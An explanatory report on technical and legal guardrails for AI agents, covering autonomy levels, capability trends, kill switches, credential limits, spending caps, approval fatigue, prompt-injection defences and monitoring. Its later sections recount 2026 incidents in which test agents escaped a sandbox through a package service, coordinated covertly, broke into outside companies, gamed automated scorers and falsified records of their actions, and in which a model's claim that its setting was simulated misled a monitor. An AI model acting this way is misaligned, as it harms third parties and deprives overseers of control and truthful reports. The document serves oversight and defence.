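# Guardrails for AI agents: technical limits, shutdown mechanisms and the law

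## What is an AI agent, and what would it mean to keep one under control?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent given the same question may search the web, open files, write and run a program, send an email or spend money, continuing until it finishes or something stops it. Companies now give agents working passwords, budgets and access to the open internet.

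A guardrail is any technical or legal measure, such as a spending cap or a statute, that limits what an AI agent may do or lets people correct it. Some statutes of this kind already existed by July 2026. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent under test got out of its testing environment that month and broke into the startup Hugging Face, and that two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" within days.

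*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used products, uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent will. Saying that agents "act" can also suggest more than it should. We can ask who is able to stop an agent without settling whether it has a will.

### The parts of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. The word "compound" matters because the model is only one component, and most of the places where people can step in are outside the model.

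An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the message first goes to ordinary software surrounding the model, called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold assembles the text that the model will process: the shop's instructions, its refund policy, the customer's message and any notes saved from earlier exchanges, which serve as the agent's memory. The shop can limit the agent at this stage by leaving information out. The agent cannot leak another customer's address if the address never enters the text and no tool can fetch it.

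The scaffold then sends the text to the model. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored on computers in a data centre that usually belongs to the model's developer or a cloud company. Running the model to produce an output is called inference. Whoever operates the computers can refuse the request, slow down the shop's account or switch the machines off. The developer may also have trained the model to decline certain requests.

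The model returns more text, in this case a request to use a tool to look up the order. The model never accesses the order database directly. The scaffold reads the request and carries it out, so this is a natural point for a check. The shop can program the scaffold to reject any tool that is not on a list, or to hold every refund above $200 until a member of staff approves it. The tool also needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system or account. The shop can issue a credential that lets the tool read orders but not change them, and can cancel it later.

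The result of the lookup is added to the text and the cycle repeats. The agent compares the order with the policy, asks for a photograph, issues the refund, writes to the customer and saves a note. A payment company moves the money, and its own limits apply regardless of what happened in the earlier steps. The shop may also run the scaffold inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

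So even dealing with a broken kettle involves a shop, a model developer, perhaps a cloud company, and a payment company, each with a control that the others lack. This division is less clear for agents that write and run their own code, because they can build new tools as they go.

### Degrees of autonomy

How much the shop's staff are involved in each refund is separate from how good the agent is. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that can use a browser, a code editor and a company's files but must get approval before every step has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

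Scales of this kind are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The framework itself adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each named for the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
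|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for advice and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve, reject, supply credentials |
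| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the logs, use an emergency off-switch |

At level 1, a clerk handles the kettle case and has the agent draft the reply. At level 4, the clerk approves the larger refunds, and at level 5 the clerk can read a log. The model and the tools can be identical at all of these levels. Feng and colleagues' central claim is that developers choose the level, and that greater capability does not require a higher one.

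That seems right about design but too optimistic about use, because an agent's level describes what people are in a position to do and is little guide to whether they will do it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers may stop paying attention and approve everything, which would leave little practical difference between a level 4 agent and a level 5 agent. They also point out that an agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to one that can do so after one click.

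*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and rival scales, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. Level 5 still deserves attention because the off-switch is the only control left at that level, so it has to work and someone has to know when to use it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. One exception they allow is an agent in a closed environment, such as a sandbox, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. The Hugging Face break-in began in a sandbox, so that exception now requires much stronger evidence that the environment is closed than it did in 2025.

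### How far agency has grown

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in 50% of cases, measured by how long a skilled human would need. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

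METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how such a number comes about. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs each model on the same tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve to the results. With t for the task's length in human time and h for the horizon, the probability of success is roughly

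p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

The formula also shows that the horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. For illustration, if β = 1 and the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But a shop that hands its payment system to an agent cares about failures even if they occur in only one case in 100.

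A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take people, rather than how long the agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so an agent may finish a job that would take a person 27 hours within one working day, and a supervisor who checks each evening may find it already done. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* relays a related concern from that report, that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

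The doubling time of METR's time horizons is less sensitive to errors in human completion times than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty about those completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reworked data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

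The larger doubt is that the tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and mostly scored by a program, while ordinary work is none of these. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google had recorded on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam criticizes the extrapolation more than METR's direct measurements, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. METR's own update found something similar on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it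 within a year.

This is only partly reassuring for the control of agents. The tasks agents do best probably overlap with those that would do the most damage if they went wrong. Breaking into a computer, for example, has a clear test of success, and METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks.

### Stopping an agent, and making the stop enforceable

A kill switch is a mechanism that lets people rapidly stop an AI system or the activity through which it does harm. For example, cancelling the refund agent's payment credential stops the harm even though the model keeps running. A graduated response escalates in steps, from slowing the system to removing a capability, suspending the system, and shutting it down. If the agent starts paying out refunds that the policy forbids, the shop might first cap refunds per hour, then remove the refund tool but let the agent keep answering questions, then freeze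 its open conversations, and only then turn it off. The trade publication TechTarget recommends this kind of layered response because a full stop also interrupts legitimate work.

Loss of control occurs when human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. If an agent overpays for an hour while staff watch and then halt it, it has malfunctioned, but staff have not lost control of it. The term begins to apply if they cannot halt it or do not know that it is overpaying. What counts as "adequately" is open to dispute, and the official definitions in the International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models cover different ranges of outcomes.

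The idea of a kill switch comes from industry. A factory machine has a red button within reach of its operator. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants also use "safety instrumented systems" that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Sensors track quantities such as pressure and temperature, and a controller separate from the one that runs the plant compares them with fixed limits. If a reading crosses a limit, the controller closes or opens valves to bring the process to a safe state. Engineers commonly design the valves to move to the safe position if the power fails. Parts of this design carry over well to AI agents. TechTarget advises keeping an agent's kill switch outside the model's reasoning loop, and locking or restricting the agent if the switch loses its network connection.

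Other parts of the refinery comparison do not apply to AI agents. A refinery stands in one known place, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model somewhere else. Engineers work out a refinery's safe state in advance, whereas stopping an agent may not be safe. Halting it between charging one account and crediting another leaves the transaction unfinished, and shutting it down may be dangerous if a hospital or a bank has come to depend on it. The warning signs are also harder to read, because a wrongful refund passes through the same tool as a proper one. Unlike a refinery, an agent pursuing a goal might also act to stay on if shutdown would keep it from finishing.

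Even a switch that works technically may not be enforceable. To enforce a measure, someone must have the power to impose it, check that it works, and act when the operator refuses. Suppose a regulator wants a human to approve every refund above $200. It needs legal authority to require this, and its inspectors would have to submit test claims and read the logs, because a screenshot of the setting isn't enough. If the shop refuses to comply, the regulator has to turn to someone else who holds a control, such as the payment company or the model's developer. Feldgoise and colleagues call such a party the "intervention owner" and observe that it may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. They want anyone who orders a shutdown to know who that is, how to reach them and how to verify the result. The bill introduced after the Hugging Face incident would let the Department of Homeland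 Security order a company to shut a model down, but DW pointed out that the department would still rely on the company's cooperation.

Limits on autonomy also need someone to check them and someone with the power to enforce them. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body tests an agent and certifies the highest level of autonomy at which it can operate. If a change to the agent's tools or environment invalidates the certificate, the developer must apply again. The certificates would provide the checking, but enforcement would still depend on a customer, a cloud company or a court being prepared to turn away agents without one.

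Who can stop the agent also depends on which model the shop uses. If the shop rents access from a developer, the developer can close the account. If it uses its own machines to run an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can run or alter, there is no account to close. A regulator would then have to look to the payment company, the network provider or the power supply if the shop refused to stop the agent.

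## Which limits on an agent's access and actions work, and for how long?

The shop with the broken kettle can limit refunds to $200 by adding a line to the agent's instructions or by programming the payment tool to reject any larger sum. The instruction works only if the model follows it. If the model misreads an amount, or a customer persuades it to make an exception, nothing else stops the payment. The payment tool compares the requested refund with the limit in the same way whatever the model has produced.

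This is why only a limit enforced outside the model can hold when the model errs or disobeys. An instruction relies on the model itself to follow it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between defences against malicious text in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Training a model to resist such text, or labelling the text as untrusted, depends on learned behaviour and gives no hard guarantee.

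Instructions are still worth writing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends telling agents the scope and bounds of each task. An agent that usually follows its instructions tests the outer limits less often, and those limits can have bugs or fail to cover the route an agent takes.

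### Access, credentials and sandboxes

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs. For example, the refund agent's credential lets it read the order database but not change it, and the database enforces that limit. The drawback is that a customer who wants a misspelt address corrected has to wait for a clerk.

Someone also has to know in advance what a task will require, which is harder for longer tasks. Popovski, in *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, suggests that company boards approve a written statement of authority for each agent, listing which decisions the agent may make and which are reserved for people.

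The rule fails if the agent can widen its own access, which it may do without any ill intent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company involving its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it. Users also loosen the limits. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

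Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent has access. The shop could issue a token that works for one order and expires in ten minutes, after which the payment service rejects it. A stolen token therefore soon stops working, but a job that runs all night needs dozens of renewals and stops if one fails. Expiry is less effective against the agent itself, because software can do a lot in ten minutes and a misbehaving agent can keep its access if renewal is automatic. Expiry constrains an agent only if something checks at each renewal whether the task still needs the access. NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on access tokens in September, but they are meant to keep tokens from attackers, not to stop an agent from misusing a token it legitimately holds.

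In a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine blocks access to outside files and networks, so the limits also apply to any program the agent writes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has limited network access by default and asks for approval before going outside the sandbox, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026). For training and testing, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use machines, a strict list of permitted network addresses where possible, and a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic.

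Legitimate work may need any of the routes that a sandbox closes, for example to download a software library, so most working sandboxes have openings. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, an upload to a company drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check stopped that too, but a list of permitted addresses might not have, because programmers use such sites every day. An agent may also escape through a flaw in the sandbox, as OpenAI's agent did in July 2026.

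### Caps on spending and speed

A cap stops an agent when it reaches a set number of dollars, tool calls or steps, whether or not its actions are sensible. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) built an agent that loops forever at simulated cost, then added a step cap and a spending ceiling that the agent could not alter. The code demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of its reliability. Hemingway started from an unverified story about a system of four agents, two of which sent each other messages in a loop for eleven days while every health check came back normal. The problem was discovered when someone opened the invoice, which was for $47,000. A ceiling of $100 a day would have limited the loss to $1,100, even if nobody had noticed the agents hitting it.

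Caps make the worst case easy to calculate. If the payment company allows refunds of up to $200 and no more than 20 an hour, the shop can lose at most $4,000 an hour through refunds, however badly the model behaves. But the caps also block refunds to honest customers when the shop sends out a bad batch of kettles and requests exceed the limit.

The calculation holds only if harm grows with whatever the cap limits, such as actions or spending. An agent can publish a customer list in one action at almost no cost, so neither kind of cap would prevent it. The cap also has to apply to all copies of the agent combined, since ten copies with separate caps can spend ten times as much.

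### Asking a person first

Requiring a person's approval can stop a single disastrous action that a cap would allow. The scaffold, the software that runs the model, makes the agent wait for approval, so the model cannot skip this step. The requirement only helps if the person pays attention to what they are approving.

Users are less likely to approve each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable for code edits, which a user can undo, but it is too late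 to step in once the agent has sent a payment.

The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls by the agents of Anthropic's business customers. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Both figures are rough because Claude classified the calls with limited information about the customers' systems. Still, they suggest that the shop could make approval workable by requiring it only for irreversible actions. At the average rate of 0.8%, a 1,000-step task would produce about eight requests, few enough for a person to read properly.

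Users pay much less attention to prompts that appear often. According to Anthropic's later figures, from August 2026, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than a company's engineers would, but that does not easily explain why the rate was lower later in a session.

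Evidence from ordinary work points the same way, though less dramatically. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews that 400 people gave to code written by AI agents for public software projects. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), estimates the shift at a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small.

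Step-by-step approval also takes a lot of time, because users cannot start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) points out. Companies have responded by having another model handle most approvals. Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default sent actions to a classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automated review interrupts about 7% of chats, whereas some business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

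This kind of classifier runs outside the agent's model, but it is also a learned model, so it can lower the error rate but can't guarantee anything. These figures also come from companies describing their own products. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of Claude Code's classifier, on an early version. In 128 scenarios designed to make the user's authorization unclear, the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% on real traffic. The scenarios were meant to be hard, so 81% is not an everyday rate, but the user should be asked when authorization is unclear.

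### Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent has to process. For example, a customer's message about a kettle might contain a line telling a shop's agent to refund every order placed that month. The agent's model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text. Training can make the model more likely to treat them differently, but can't guarantee that it will.

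CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the two separate. A planning model receives the shop's request but never the customer's message. It writes a short program to fetch the message, extract the order number, look up the order, and issue a refund if the conditions hold. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. To extract the order number, it passes the message to a second model that has no tools and can only return a value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels against the shop's policies before every tool call. The injected line cannot add a step to the program, though it may corrupt the order number.

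Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, running 949 attack cases on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran it separately. Protecting each agent separately did not fully protect the team, because in every attack that still succeeded, one agent had passed outside text to another, which took it as an instruction. A version that also separates instructions from data between agents reduced the success rate to 0.0%.

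On this test, protection helped older models most. Without it, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks chosen for the test, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in large trials.

CaMeL makes agents less useful because the planner has to write its program before seeing any results. On 112 professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since each click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out about 40 branches per task to cover what might appear, and the agents kept at most 57% of leading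 models' performance.

A misleading image on a web page could still push their system's agent down a harmful branch that was already in the plan. CaMeL fixes which actions can run but relies on policy checks to catch false or misdirected data. In the reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with its policies on blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models.

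CaMeL also assumes that the planning model is working for the user. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Separating out the customer's text doesn't prevent such an incident, because the planner itself would write the unwanted step, and only the policy checks could still block it.

### How small failure rates add up

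Suppose a limit fails once in 1,000 steps, and that failures are independent, meaning that what happens at one step has no bearing on the next. The limit holds for a single step with probability 0.999 and for 1,000 steps in a row with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

For a 100-step task it is about 10%. A limit that was good enough for last year's short tasks can therefore become inadequate just because agents now work for longer.

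It is reasonable to assume that a limit fails independently at each step if the agent makes random mistakes, but this is too optimistic for a capable agent that searches for gaps. Suppose there are 1,000 possible routes past a limit and one is open. An agent that picks a route at random each time has a 63% chance of finding the open one within 1,000 tries. An agent that keeps track of failed routes and tries each one once is certain to find it. It can then use that route at every later step, so over 1,000 steps the limit would fail about 500 times on average, compared with once for the random agent. An agent can search for gaps without malice. The agent that turned to a public website after a failed upload was trying to deliver a report. NIST, NSA and CISA advise building controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

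Limits often miss the same dangerous actions, so adding a second one helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If two limits each failed once in 1,000 steps and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same step once in a million. In Anthropic's experiment with testers, for example, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. People caught six of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. Using both would have raised the share caught from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

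Limiting the number of attempts is more promising, because each attempt gives an agent another chance to get a harmful action through. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research devised. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an agent would have a 20% chance of getting at least one harmful action through in three tries and a 97% chance in fifty. The weakness of returning to manual approval is that the user may have stopped reading the prompts.

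### What official guidance asks of deployers

Singapore published the first government framework for AI agents in January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, it recommends that organisations choose suitable uses, limit agents' autonomy and access, define checkpoints for human approval, and restrict agents to approved services. It also covers limits on writing to databases and regular audits to counter people's tendency to trust automated systems too much (Mayer Brown, 2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* adds that approval requests should be "contextual and digestible". This fits the evidence that people scrutinize plans more closely than single commands. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide, so it is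 not binding.

The US work is at an earlier stage. NIST began an initiative on agent standards by inviting comments on security threats until March 9 and on agents' identity and authorization until April 2, ExecutiveGov reported. In late October, Booth (2026) was still setting out principles for the identity work in a series of blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and is taking comments on it until December 18. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are more concrete, but they are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test agents. They mention deployers, such as the shop, only as a group to whom the practices may also apply.

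Contracts can make this kind of guidance binding. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work may influence procurement requirements, and Singapore's framework recommends contracts that divide responsibility for security among the companies involved. If the shop's payment company made least privilege a condition of service, it could cut off the shop for ignoring that condition, without waiting for a regulator.

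## Can people notice a misbehaving agent and stop it in time?

When the limits on an agent fail, stopping it before it does serious harm takes five steps. Suppose the shop's agent starts refunding orders that nobody has complained about. A person or program has to detect the jump in refunds. Staff then check the cause, since a bad batch of kettles would also increase refunds. Someone with the authority to interrupt refunds decides to do so, and someone carries out that decision by cancelling the agent's payment credential. Finally, staff confirm that the refunds have stopped and that no second copy of the agent is still running with another credential.

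The agent keeps working during all five steps, so each delay adds to the possible loss. With refunds capped at $4,000 an hour, the shop loses at most $2,000 if the steps take half an hour in total, but up to $672,000 if nobody notices for a week. Even a quick alarm doesn't help if the person who receives it decides to let the agent continue, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

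Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The OpenAI agents that broke into it were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet.

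The first signs appeared during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent left a note in the package service on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began replying, so agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages through the service. By May 26, agents had also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not learn how significant these findings were.

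On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board. They had verified much of the problem, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before.

The agents' heavy traffic knocked the package service offline late on July 4. The next day responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. By July 8, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

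The July 5 response competently repaired a vulnerable service but left the agents' behaviour unchanged. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an unreleased research model, during the weeks when agents could use the first message board. Clearing the board probably did little to change what the model had learned to look for.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, mostly over a weekend. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given test tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

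Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits a detection system that uses language models to sort security signals. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. At that point it still did not know whose agents were responsible.

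OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies matched their evidence on July 20, and OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility on July 21.

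OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, and only because the agents had also set off an alarm at OpenAI itself. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. But a company that runs agents shouldn't have to rely on the victim of an attack to find out that its agents were responsible.

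The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on other services without permission. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

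### Why stopping the agents took so long

After the alert on July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test runs. During those hours, the agents read the 956 secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. An agent that acts every two seconds can take about 10,000 actions in that long.

Confirming the shutdown took even longer. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but on July 29 they found another version of the model and shut that down too. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent.

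An agent can also leave behind credentials that still work after it is shut down. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. If OpenAI had stopped only the first group of agents, the second could still have used the keys. At the shop, staff who shut down the refund agent would also have to cancel any credentials it had copied or shared.

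Several safeguards failed or were missing. The sandbox blocked direct internet access but not the indirect route through the package service, and many workloads shared one credential for that service. OpenAI had tools that monitor models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It had also left out the instructions and checks it gives customers' agents. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That is encouraging for customers, but companies will keep removing safeguards to find out what new models can do, so the models they understand least will often run with the fewest protections.

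### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of a sandbox. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

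The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic started its review on July 23, halted its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and notified the organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It then used credentials from one of those systems to get further into a security company's infrastructure. The third, an internal research model, broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

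Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs missed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August, after it had gone unnoticed since January. According to Axios, Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing.

Anthropic already had the evidence, because the models' actions and reasoning were logged as they worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and did so after the fact. Logs make an investigation possible, but stopping an agent requires a person or an automated system to read them while the agent is running.

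### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading this text, usually with another model, to detect unwanted intentions or actions. It can give an earlier warning than monitoring actions alone, because an agent may write about breaking into a system well before it tries.

OpenAI has made this kind of monitoring its main response to the incident. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. For models in the class of its newer Astra model, it requires monitoring for all tool use. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

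That claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead anyway. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so their performance on the July transcripts is weak evidence of how well they would detect a new kind of incident.

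Independent research also supports monitoring an agent's written reasoning, at least on difficult tasks. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to make use of a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for a monitor to tell that the model had used the clue. An attack lasting several days should require a lot of reasoning, so this kind of monitoring should be well suited to detecting it.

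An agent's reasoning can also be more reliable than the record of its actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained falsified records of the agent's actions. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning. All the falsifications found were small tests, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out more subtle ones.

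In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, the model kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later ran a monitor over the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. When the reasoning was left out, it flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's incident, the same monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not written about it.

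It therefore seems sensible to run one monitor with access to the agent's reasoning and one without, and to investigate when either raises an alarm. This would catch more misbehavior but also produce more false alarms.

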